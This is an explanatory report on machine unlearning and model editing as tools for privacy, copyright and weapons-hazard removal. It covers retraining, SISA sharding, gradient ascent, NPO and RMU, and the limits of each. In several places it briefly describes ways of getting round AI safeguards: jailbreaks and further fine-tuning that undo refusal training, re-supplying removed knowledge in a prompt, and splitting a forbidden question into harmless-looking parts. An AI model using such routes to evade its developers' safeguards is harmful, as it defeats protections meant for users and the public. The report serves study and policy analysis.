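# Machine unlearning and model editing as a basis for law and policy: erasure, correction, copyright remedies and hazard removal

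## How a trained model holds information and where it can be blocked

Machine unlearning covers methods meant to make a trained AI model behave as if it lacked certain data or knowledge. Model editing is narrower. An engineer makes a small, targeted change so that a model answers differently about one fact. Lawmakers, judges and safety planners are interested in both because the obvious alternatives, destroying the whole model or leaving the offending material in it, are harsh. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) dates the legal interest to about 2016, when the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) with a right to have personal data erased. Most of the research is much newer. Researchers posted 428 papers on the subject to the main preprint server in 2024, up to early December, which by the paper's count is more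 than in all earlier years together.

Three groups of people ask for removal, and they want different things. People exercising data rights want a company to stop holding or using information about them. Some object to the lack of consent, others mainly to a chatbot repeating their address to strangers. Copyright holders want a model not to reproduce their work or something very close to it, and many also object to the copying done for training. People worried about weapons want a model that cannot help a novice build a biological or chemical weapon, wherever the capability came from, and they care little about any single document.

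### From documents to weights

A program can easily delete a customer from a database. It finds the row, erases it, and can run the same search again to confirm that nothing is left. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, instead of rows. A procedure uses these numbers to compute which token, meaning a word or fragment of a word, is likely to come next.

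Training sets a model's weights. In *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, four Canadian privacy regulators describe how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. During pretraining, the software went through trillions of words, more than 99 percent of them from publicly accessible sources, predicting each next token and adjusting the weights slightly to make the correct prediction more likely. OpenAI then fine-tuned the models, adjusting the same weights with much less material. Human trainers wrote examples of good answers and ranked several of the model's answers to the same question, and the software adjusted the weights to favor the answers that ranked highest. Developers also use fine-tuning to train a model to decline certain requests.

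In simplified form, one step of training looks like this:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g(x_t, \theta_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $x_t$ for the text that the software processes at step $t$, and $\eta$ for a small step size. The gradient $g$ is the direction in which the prediction error on that text rises fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. Each adjustment depends on the text and on the weights just before it, and therefore on every earlier text. Suppose a page about a woman named Susan comes up halfway through training. It shifts a great many weights by tiny amounts, and the software computes every later adjustment from the shifted weights. Subtracting the page's adjustment at the end would not give the model that would have existed without the page, because all the later adjustments would have been different too.

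OpenAI gave the Canadian regulators much the same explanation of why it cannot delete a person from an existing model, and added that it has no record of which data changed which weights. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, but Bogen and colleagues describe the problem the same way, and they include university computer scientists and law professors as well as employees of Google and Microsoft.

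A developer can search the training data, remove documents and train a new model on the rest, at great expense. Even the search is difficult. OpenAI told the regulators that its training text has no index by person, that looking for one individual takes custom-built procedures and a lot of computing power, and that with a common name it may be unable to tell whose data it has found. Gray and Smith (2025) note in *Technologist Roundtable*, a summary of a meeting between academic experts and data-protection regulators, that people write the same street address in many ways and a deletion has to catch every version.

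### Memorized text and latent information

Much of what training leaves in the weights is general, such as grammar or the usual form of an address, but models also memorize some specific training data. Memorization is the storing of a piece of training data so that the model can reproduce it exactly or nearly so. It came to public attention when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's output of its articles, and when researchers at Google DeepMind used specially built prompts to get a 2023 version of ChatGPT to emit verbatim training data. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that its models "do not contain or store copies" of what they learned from. That is accurate in the sense that nobody could find a file of the text in the weights, but a model can still output someone's phone number exactly.

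Models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated in their training data, which is one reason developers remove duplicates. An expert at the roundtable cautioned that this does not always prevent memorization, since models also memorize some passages for other reasons, such as their novelty.

Latent information, which a model can infer or produce although no single training document states it, is harder to deal with. Gray and Smith give the example of a training set with one sentence mentioning that Lucy will visit John at home on Saturday and another mentioning that John lives in Washington, DC. Together they imply that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday, though neither states it. If Lucy asks the developer to erase that information, a search for it will find nothing. The developer could delete the sentence about her visit or the one about where John lives, though the second is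 arguably not hers to erase. Even then, in a collection of billions of documents, other sentences may well support the same inference.

Bogen and colleagues give cases with more at stake. A model retrained without any document containing a particular phone number may still produce that number, because it has learned from other numbers what they look like. A user who enters some public details about a person may get back a statement about that person's health, which the model has inferred from data about similar people. The statement may do harm even if it is false. What developers call capabilities are further along the same scale. The formulas of some toxic molecules can be derived from high-school chemistry, but removing all high-school chemistry from a model to prevent this would remove far more than anyone asked for.

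The roundtable experts thought that a test of removal should look for word-for-word copying if the method is meant to stop that, and for the facts, in any wording, if the method is meant to protect someone's privacy.

### The model and the system around it

ChatGPT is a product that combines a model with ordinary software, such as the screen where people type, filters that check inputs and outputs, and often a web search tool. The software usually also adds a system prompt, a text written by the developer, to each conversation without showing it to the user. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a typical arrangement for developers who pay to use the model, with input filters against abuse and a fixed opening text that restates the company's safety policy.

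For someone who wants their data removed, web search may matter as much as the model's weights. OpenAI warns in its help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* that ChatGPT may search the web and find personal information there. When the Canadian investigators put the same questions to both models, GPT-4 with browsing disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5, which had no browsing feature. Newer systems also store information in other places. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) list document collections, long-term memories and caches (temporary copies kept for speed) among the places where information can survive a change to the model, or from which it can return. They conclude that success on the model alone does not establish that the deployed system has met the request.

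Whether filters can block information also depends on who runs the model. With a hosted model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and every question and answer passes through its filters. People reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs connect to it. Many of the most capable models work this way, according to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of safeguards for open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. The surrounding system doesn't come with them, so whoever runs the model decides whether to add filters.

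### Where a developer can intervene

Information can be blocked at five points between a document on the web and a user's screen: the training data, the weights, the prompt, the output and the decision to release.

The earliest way to block information is to leave unwanted material out of the training data, a practice known as pretraining data filtering. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company excludes known sources that aggregate large amounts of personal data, filters the rest to reduce personal information, and removes duplicates. The roundtable experts also discussed ways to train a model that make later removal easier. A developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, just before adding risky data, and redo only the training after that point if someone objects. Differential privacy, a mathematical technique, limits how much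 a model can learn from any single piece of data. All of these measures must be planned in advance, and they don't help with a model that is already in service.

Methods of changing the weights range from retraining from scratch, to imitating the result of retraining with less computation, to refusal training, which makes a model decline a request but may leave the underlying information in place. Refusal training is easy to get around. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites a long line of work on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's training, and on further fine-tuning that has the same effect. Removing the information itself is difficult because a model mixes it with everything else it has learned. The roundtable experts warned that unlearning material about bioweapons may make a model worse at science in general, or even at writing essays.

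A developer can screen what users type and add its own instructions to the prompt, though Bogen and colleagues call such instructions generally imprecise. A user can also paste in a document that the developer removed from the training data, and the model can then reason about it. Researchers call this "ununlearning."

An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. It may compare the text with a list of blocked items or use a classifier, which is a second model that sorts text into categories. Jailbreaks can defeat filters as well. Filters are also awkward for privacy because the operator has to keep a person's details in order to block them.

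The decision about how to release a model comes last and constrains all the others. A company can keep the model private, host it behind filters, or publish the weights. If it publishes them, only the changes it made to the data and the weights still apply, and anyone who downloads the model can train it further. A company can respond to a court order by adding a filter if it hosts the model, but it has no comparable option once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

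### What developers deploy

The clearest statement on practice comes from the July 2025 roundtable held by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit. The experts agreed that retraining and weight-changing methods were still mainly research topics, that developers did not yet routinely use either to meet removal requests, and that most developers relied on filters to suppress unwanted output. They blamed cost, side effects on other abilities and the difficulty of deciding exactly what to remove. The panel was small. Its summary names four academic researchers, two of whom, A. Feder Cooper and Ken Ziyu Liu, also co-wrote the Bogen paper, so the agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it seems.

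The Canadian findings of May 2026 are better evidence for the same conclusion, at least for one large company. OpenAI told the regulators that "reverse-training" a model to account for a deletion is not currently feasible. When it grants a deletion request, it puts the person's details on a blocklist to keep them out of ChatGPT's answers, and filters them out of future training runs. It takes these steps only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person asking, which the regulators thought would often be impossible. This is consistent with OpenAI's help page, where the company offers to stop information from appearing in responses but makes no promise about the weights.

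The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) lists changes made since the launch of ChatGPT: a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other identifiers before pretraining, a finer blocklist that can hide single details about a public figure, and the use of web search to steer answers toward up-to-date information when someone asks for a correction. These measures act on the data, the output and the search tool, and none of them alters the weights of a model already in use.

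The company also retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and did not build its current models on top of them. This comes close to an idea the roundtable had discussed with some skepticism, which was to collect deletion requests and carry them out together at the next full retraining. A person whose request succeeds gets a filter for now, and a later model may contain less of their data.

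It is hard for outsiders to judge how well any of this works. OpenAI refused the regulators' request to examine its systems. It reported that in an internal evaluation, GPT-3.5 blocked private or sensitive information in 98 percent of cases and GPT-4 in 100 percent, but the regulators noted that it supplied nothing to corroborate the figures.

Developers worried about weapons have also been moving toward filtering harmful material out of the training data. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has written that removing harmful information after pretraining "can be challenging," and has tested a classifier that removes it beforehand. Other companies report similar filtering, including OpenAI for its open-weight gpt-oss models. But when the research group EleutherAI looked into it for its 2025 *Deep Ignorance* announcement, none of them had explained how they filtered or how much they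 removed, so outsiders could not tell how much difference the filtering made.

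## What it means to remove something from a model

Suppose Susan's web page was in a chatbot's training data, and she asks the developer to remove her phone number. The developer could try to produce a model that behaves as if it had never processed her page. It could try to produce a model that does not contain her number, whichever document it came from. Or it could stop the chatbot from giving the number out. Researchers have called all three "unlearning," but a developer can achieve one without achieving the others.

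### Removing the influence of data

In the oldest and most exact sense of removal, a developer has removed the influence of some documents if training without them would have been equally likely to produce the resulting model. The definition compares probabilities because training starts from random weights and processes the documents in random order, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models.

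Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, state the usual approximate version, which earlier researchers adapted from differential privacy. Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the documents to remove (the "forget set"), $A$ the training procedure and $U$ the procedure that changes the finished model. For every set $R$ of possible models, two inequalities must hold:

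$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

In words, for any set of possible models, the shortcut $U$ must produce a model in that set with almost the same probability as retraining without the removed data. The small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set how much the two probabilities may differ, and if both are zero the removal is exact.

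Let $R$ be the set of models that complete Susan's number when someone types her name, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$. If one in 1,000 retrained models would complete it, then at most about 1.2 in 1,000 of the models from $U$ may do so. But suppose the number also appears on her employer's website, nobody asked for that page to be removed, and 40 percent of retrained models would complete the number. The definition then requires between 36 and 44 percent of the models from $U$ to complete it too.

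Triantafillou and colleagues make the same point with shapes. A model learns to recognize circles from many examples and stars from very few. If the developer removes two circles and a star and retrains, the new model gets the star wrong but still recognizes the two circles, because it learned about circles from the others. When a model never depended much on the documents in question, the correct way to remove their influence may be to leave the model as it is, which someone who has asked for deletion may not expect.

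Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, object that closeness to a retrained model doesn't guarantee anything about behavior. They flipped the signs of some weights in five image classifiers, a change of at most 2 percent overall, and accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points. This is good evidence against judging a method by the numerical distance between two sets of weights. It doesn't count against the definition above, because two procedures that produce nearly the same mix of models also produce nearly the same mix of behavior. But they are right that meeting the definition doesn't guarantee acceptable behavior, since a retrained model may itself misbehave.

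### Removing knowledge

Someone worried about weapons wants a model to lose its knowledge of how to make them, whichever documents it learned from. For such cases, Triantafillou and colleagues extend the definition. Let $S^{\text{full}}$ be every training example that shows the unwanted concept or behavior, and let $S$ be the sample of them that the developer has collected. The method gets only $S$, so it has to generalize from that sample to produce a result indistinguishable from $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, a model trained without any of the examples. The paper cites experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed for a complete list of examples failed badly when the developer had found only some of them.

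In practice, $S^{\text{full}}$ may be impossible to list. Very general abilities, such as detecting edges in a picture, may have no natural set of examples, and Triantafillou and colleagues leave these abilities out of their definition. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) show in *Position*, a conference paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning," that ordinary requests are vague too. "Forget Stephen King" could cover the novelist's life, the books, quotations from them or discussion of the films. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital.

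Another approach is to look for the knowledge inside the model. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, record the numbers that a model computes on its way to an answer, before and after unlearning, and train a simple classifier to read information from them. They split what the original model's internal activity $B$ reveals about a target $Y$ into two parts:

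$$I(Y;B) = I^{B}_{\text{uniq}} + I_{\cap}$$

The first term is information found only in the original model, which the method has removed. The second is information that both models share, which they call residual knowledge. They use "shallow unlearning" for cases where a model's answers change but the information remains readable inside it. Their measure is narrower than its name suggests, because in their tests $Y$ was whether a text belonged to the forget set, not whether the model holds the facts in the text. The formula also includes no comparison with a retrained model, which might carry some of the same information.

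Model editing replaces knowledge. An engineer who edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome wants it to answer "Rome" however someone phrases the question. The usual test is whether the new answer appears, but passing it doesn't establish that the old association is gone. Xu and colleagues would count an edit as removal only to the extent that someone has looked for what remains of the old association.

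The two 2026 papers on terminology agree that researchers have mixed up different problems, but they disagree about which one should be called "unlearning." Triantafillou and colleagues would use the word for removing a concept and call the removal of listed data "untraining," while Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing listed data and find other names for everything else. A contract or court order that requires a company to "unlearn" something is therefore ambiguous even to specialists.

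### Suppressing output

Suppression makes unwanted output less likely but may leave the underlying information in the model. Yoon and colleagues find that much of the published research on language-model unlearning aims at suppression. Some methods train a model to give certain words a lower probability. Others scramble its internal activity on certain topics until the answers are useless, or train it to reply "I don't know." Filters leave the weights unchanged. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that cut a small model's compliance with hazardous requests by 91 percent, but the model's score on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks only fell from 49 to 48 percent. The method's developers acknowledge that it mainly steers the model toward refusing.

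Suppression can leave a general skill in place, as Yoon and colleagues' best example shows. A company trains a model on worked mathematical solutions copied without permission from another firm's model, and its model gets better at mathematics in general. The other firm demands removal. The company could train its model to refuse every problem in the copied set and pass a test made up of those problems, while keeping the improved ability. A model retrained without the solutions would lack that ability, unless other data had taught it the same thing.

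Alkhatib and colleagues still think output is what matters. They prefer a model that trained on people's data but comes with a certificate that it will not reveal private information about them to a model that never trained on the data but may reveal such information anyway. Under their definition, a developer chooses two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The model must give acceptable answers to at least a share $1-\alpha$ of questions about material it should keep, and fail on at least a share $\beta$ of questions about material it should forget. The developer may use any means to achieve this, including changing the weights.

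A promise that a chatbot will reveal someone's private details at most 1 percent of the time is easier for that person to understand than $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. But the percentage holds only if later questions resemble the ones used to calculate it, and someone trying to extract a secret will pick unusual questions. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though they expect statistical methods to manage it. They also concede that data-protection law may require a company not to use the data at all, which a guarantee about output would not satisfy.

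### Five premises behind removal on demand

The case for letting people demand removal from a trained model depends on five premises:

1. Someone can identify what has to go.
2. A method can take it out of the model.
3. Someone can check that it is gone.
4. It stays out.
5. Once it is out, the harm ends.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. Each mismatch undermines at least one of the premises, though the paper doesn't organize the mismatches around them.

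They argue that suppressing output is no substitute for removing training data, which counts against the premise that a method can remove its target. Retraining from scratch can remove documents, but it is very expensive. Most of the cheaper methods for language models only try to make certain answers less likely. If a statute requires data to be removed, a method that cannot guarantee removal probably won't satisfy the statute.

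The premise also assumes that the method removes the target and nothing else, so their warning about unintended consequences applies. A filter broad enough to stop all pictures of Spider-Man may also block lawful parodies and other superheroes in red and blue. Even a perfect method can expose the data of people who never asked for deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves this only for some tasks. For those tasks, under any definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies, an attacker who controls a few of the participants can reconstruct nearly all the training data.

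Cooper and colleagues also distinguish a model from its outputs and from the uses people make of those outputs. The first distinction makes removal hard to verify. Testers usually question a model and see whether the unwanted material comes back, but a finite list of questions cannot establish what the weights hold. The second distinction weakens the premise that removal ends the harm. A user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule may need only an explanation of one harmless-looking reaction, and no change to the model can anticipate every such case.

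Removing training data does not guarantee that the model stops producing similar output. This remaining mismatch affects both identifying the target and ending the harm, and researchers can test it on actual models.

### Mickey Mouse and the deleted phone number

CommonCanvas is a family of models that generate images from written prompts. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), its developers trained it on roughly 70 million images with Creative Commons licenses, which permit reuse. This is close to what a company would get by removing every unlicensed picture of Mickey Mouse and retraining from scratch. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse," it still produced a figure that Cooper and colleagues think could be judged "substantially similar" to Disney's character, a key test for infringement in US copyright law. Alkhatib and colleagues also got pictures of SpongeBob SquarePants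 from CommonCanvas models.

CommonCanvas can generate Mickey Mouse because its training data included photographs that people took of him at Disney World and shared under free licenses. Many of the training images lacked captions, so the developers generated captions automatically, which may be how the name became attached to the figure. The problem is therefore mainly a failure to identify what should be removed. Developers who sort pictures by license will keep these photographs, while those who delete every picture of Mickey will lose some that their owners were happy to share, and may also have to delete pictures of other cartoon mice. An output filter avoids this choice, but the filter itself needs information about what Mickey looks like.

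Cooper and colleagues offer a thought experiment in which a model might still generate Susan's deleted phone number because it has learned the format of such numbers. Taken literally, this is a weak objection. A US number has seven digits after the area code, so a random guess has roughly a one in ten million chance of being hers, and digits that the model does not connect with her do her little harm. If a retrained model outputs her number when prompted with her name, the likelier explanation is that the developer missed a copy.

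Copies are easy to miss when deleting text from training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens that it had memorized, meaning that it completed the second half word for word when given the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. In this and similar runs with smaller and larger models, the new models could still complete up to 40 percent of the deleted passages.

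A search of the data found near-duplicates of every text in a random sample of these survivors. A stricter filter, which deleted any text sharing five or more consecutive tokens with a target, reduced the figure to about 1 percent. Much of what remained was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. But this filter removed 31 percent of the training data, whereas deleting exact copies had removed only 0.05 percent.

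The 40 percent figure does not measure how often private facts survive, because many of the surviving passages were standard wording from websites about family names or study guides. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on another model, likewise found that software licenses and other boilerplate were especially common among memorized texts. A phone number that directories have copied and reformatted many times is much more like the texts in the experiment than one that appears on a single page, which has no near-duplicates from which a model could still learn it.

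Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could defeat the search on purpose. They trained existing models further on copies of a recent Google blog post with random letters switched between upper and lower case. The models learned to reproduce the original, though a search for matching runs of tokens would not have found it in their new training data.

### Knowledge supplied again in the prompt

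Even if a developer finds every copy of a piece of information, a user can put it back. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes "tiger" perfectly. A user then writes that a tiger is a big striped cat and asks a question about tigers. The model can answer because it still has "cat," "big" and "striped." To prevent this, the developer would have to remove those concepts too, and the model would then get zebras wrong.

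Shumailov and colleagues write the result as $M(x) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + x)$, meaning that, given the right prompt, the model $\hat{M}$ that has lost the knowledge answers a question $x$ much as the original model $M$ did. For example, a model trained without the word "bomb" may still produce a recipe for one if a user describes what a bomb is and the model has kept enough chemistry. Retraining from scratch does not prevent this, so the example counts against the premise that any removal method, however good, keeps knowledge out. They conclude that developers will also need to filter prompts and answers, but note that filters are limited too, since a user can split a forbidden question into parts that look harmless.

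This argument is based on how language models work, and the paper does not measure how much help a model gives after such a prompt. The user also has to supply the missing information, so a novice who does not know what to paste in gains much less than an expert with one gap to fill. Removal may therefore still be worthwhile against novices.

Shumailov and colleagues expressly leave privacy aside. In the simplest privacy case the problem does not arise, because anyone who can paste Susan's address into a prompt already has it. The problem remains when the model adds information, for example by inferring a person's health from public details that a user enters.

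### What a law may accept

A lawyer could reply that the five premises set the bar too high, because the law often asks only for reasonable effort. Cooper and colleagues largely agree, despite their doubts. Some privacy laws make allowance for deletion that would take "disproportionate effort." In 2019 the EU's highest court treated a request to Google as a matter of hiding search results about a person, not necessarily of deleting the stored data. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if a company has made its best efforts to remove specific data and suppress related output, a regulator need not seek massive fines when the model still produces something similar. They add that suppression often seems to be what the parties really care about. Yoon and colleagues accept that suppression is often enough when the only worry is what users will see.

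This reply is convincing when the harm is exposure. If Susan wants to stop strangers from getting her phone number from a chatbot, a filter that nearly always works gives her most of what she wants, and she may not care whether the model's weights still contain the number.

The case for hiding a model's output instead of removing the material is much less convincing when the complaint is about use. If Susan objects that a company trained on her data without her consent, hiding the output does not address her objection. Cooper and colleagues also note that removal may be necessary for material that is itself illegal, such as images of child sexual abuse. A company that has published a model's weights also cannot make other people run its filter.

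Reasonable effort also leaves two of the premises in place. Someone still has to decide what the effort should cover. If Susan wants pictures of herself taken out of an image model's training data, the developer must decide whether that includes family photographs and street scenes in which she is in the background. Filtering the model's output requires similar decisions. Someone also has to check the result. Cooper and colleagues expect that a regulator would judge suppression by how hard it is to extract the hidden information, so someone has to try to extract it.

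## How unlearning and model editing work

What a regulator can accept as reasonable effort depends on what each method can do, what it guarantees and what it costs the developer.

### Retraining and sharding

Retraining from scratch without the deleted documents meets the exact definition of removal, because the new model never processed them. A trustworthy record of the training run is enough to prove this without searching the weights for traces.

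*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that gives the same guarantee with less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer splits the training data at random into, say, 20 shards, with each document in only one of them, and trains a separate model on each shard. Within a shard, the developer trains on a first slice of the data and saves the weights, then trains on the first and second slices together and saves again, and so on. When a user asks a question, all 20 models answer and the system returns the majority answer. To delete a document, the developer goes back to the weights saved just before its slice was added and retrains only that model from there, because the other 19 never processed the document.

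One deletion therefore costs at most a twentieth of a full training run. The saved weights reduce this by up to another third on average. But the saving shrinks as requests accumulate. Each request has a 1 in 20 chance of landing in any particular shard, so with $S$ shards and $K$ random requests handled together, the share of shards that need retraining is on average

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}$$

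With 20 shards, one request affects 5 percent of them, and ten requests affect about 40 percent on average. A hundred requests affect an average of 99.4 percent ($1 - 0.95^{100} = 0.994$), which usually means all 20. Bourtoule and colleagues found experimentally that the advantage of sharding disappeared once requests outnumbered shards by more than three to one.

They thought this would rarely matter, because Google's figures on the right to be forgotten suggested about one request per million records. But the formula depends on the number of requests, not the size of the dataset. At that rate, a collection of a billion documents would bring 1,000 requests, and 20 shards would save no computation. The developer could handle each request as it arrives, but 100 requests would then take as much computation as five full training runs, compared with one for waiting and retraining everything.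 Even a single person's request can require a lot of retraining, because deleting 30 scattered pages that give their phone number would affect about 16 of the 20 shards.

Using more shards postpones the problem but gives each model less training data. On a simple task with shopping records, Bourtoule and colleagues processed eight deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, they processed 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of pictures with the right label among the model's top five predictions fell by 19 percentage points. They could reduce such losses by starting from a model already trained on public images, but the guarantee then covers only the data added afterwards.

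A developer also has to adopt SISA before training begins. In their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) judge it rarely practical for large language models because it needs a special training process and much more storage. Researchers are still improving it for small image classifiers, as in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026). Another early approach mathematically certified removal without retraining, but only for linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than a neural network. According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025), researchers came to prefer approximate methods because they need less computation and preserve more of the original model's accuracy.

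### Making an answer less likely

Most approximate methods start from the finished model and train it a little further. Xu and colleagues write their common goal as making the following sum small:

$$J = \lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r + \gamma\,\Omega$$

The forget term $L_f$ is high while the model still shows the unwanted knowledge. The retain term $L_r$ is high if the model gets worse on material it should keep, and $\Omega$ grows as the weights move away from their original values. The developer chooses the three multipliers, which set how much each term counts. Methods differ mainly in how they define $L_f$.

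Suppose a model has learned that Edda Varley, an invented dentist, lives in Leeds. Given the words "Edda Varley lives in," it continues with "Leeds" 80 percent of the time. Ordinary training would subtract the gradient to make "Leeds" more likely. Gradient ascent adds it instead:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \eta\, g(x_f, \theta_{t-1})$$

Here $x_f$ is the sentence about her home. The method runs training backwards, but only approximately, because the developer starts from the final weights rather than the weights the model had when it first processed the sentence. It requires no special preparation and little computation.

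Its weakness is that it has no built-in stopping point. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the developer can always reduce the forget term further by making "Leeds" even less likely, long after the model has stopped giving that answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show with a simple classifier that the size of each update is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the unwanted answer, so the updates grow as that answer becomes less likely. The weights keep changing, and the model soon produces gibberish on every subject, which the researchers call catastrophic collapse.

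Negative preference optimization, or NPO, adds a brake. The developer keeps a copy of the original model and compares the two models' probabilities for the unwanted answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the changing model gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the brake works. The loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the one from gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was. With $\beta = 1$, the pushes against "Leeds" in the simple classifier would be:

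| Probability of "Leeds" | Push under gradient ascent | Push under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues prove, for logistic regression only, that NPO moves a model away from its original state exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does. They also tested both methods on a 7-billion-weight language model with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The aim was to make a model trained on all 200 resemble one that had never been trained on some of them. When the model had to forget 1 percent of the authors, gradient ascent came closest at its sixth step and then quickly got worse, and the best step to stop at varied between cases with no clear pattern. When it had to forget 10 percent, only NPO combined with a retain term passed a statistical test of resemblance while keeping most of the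 model's other abilities. The model had learned about the invented authors in a short round of extra training, so these facts may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining.

After NPO, the model tended to answer questions about the forgotten authors fluently but with the wrong details. A model treated this way might wrongly say that Edda lives in Bristol. A retrained model would behave similarly because it would have to guess, but Edda may find a false address no better than the true one.

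Neither method guarantees that the information is gone. Newer variants mostly improve the balance between forgetting and keeping. Xu and colleagues report that, in a comparison on TOFU under matched conditions, SimNPO, a simplified descendant of NPO, did better than representation misdirection on a combined score for memorization, privacy and general usefulness. Gradient difference, which adds a retain term to gradient ascent, suppressed the targets strongly but scored badly on privacy because it behaved differently from a model trained without them. When the researchers left privacy out of the score, gradient difference moved ahead. A company choosing a method to satisfy a court could therefore choose differently depending on which score the court cares about.

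### Scrambling the model's activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes these activations instead of targeting particular answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced RMU together with 4,157 multiple-choice questions that test knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

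Before training, the developer draws a random direction $u$ and multiplies it by a large number $c$. Let $a(x)$ be the original model's activations on a text $x$ at a chosen layer, and $a'(x)$ those of the model being changed. The developer then adjusts the weights to make this sum small:

$$L = \lVert a'(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert a'(x_r) - a(x_r) \rVert^2$$

The first term pulls activations on the forget text $x_f$ toward the random target. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps activations on the retain text $x_r$ where they were. The online post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* describes the aim as scrambling activations on hazardous data while leaving the rest unchanged. The method takes little compute even for large models because the developer needs to update only three layers.

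The target is random because a random direction is very unlikely to have any meaning in the model. *Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a space with thousands of dimensions, such a direction is almost certainly at nearly a right angle to the direction for any given concept. Later layers then receive activations that they cannot use to work out an answer. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token and leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. The developer has to keep the same direction throughout, because if it changed at every step, the pushes would go in unrelated directions and the activations would stay close to where they began.

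To use RMU on Edda, a developer would put texts about her in the forget set and texts about other people in the retain set. Afterwards the model would probably produce nonsense when asked where she lives or what her profession is. RMU scrambles the activations on whatever is in the forget texts and cannot target her address alone, so it is better suited to removing a whole subject than a single fact.

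Even then, the boundary depends on the retain set. In the original experiments, Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, fell from 64 to 31 percent on the biology questions and from 44 to 28 percent on the cybersecurity questions. Random guessing would score 25 percent. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only one point. But the retain set consisted of general Wikipedia text, and the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found another side effect: a single word from the forget set can disrupt the answer to an otherwise harmless question. For example, a model that had unlearned Edda might fail to summarize an email about parking because her name is in the signature.

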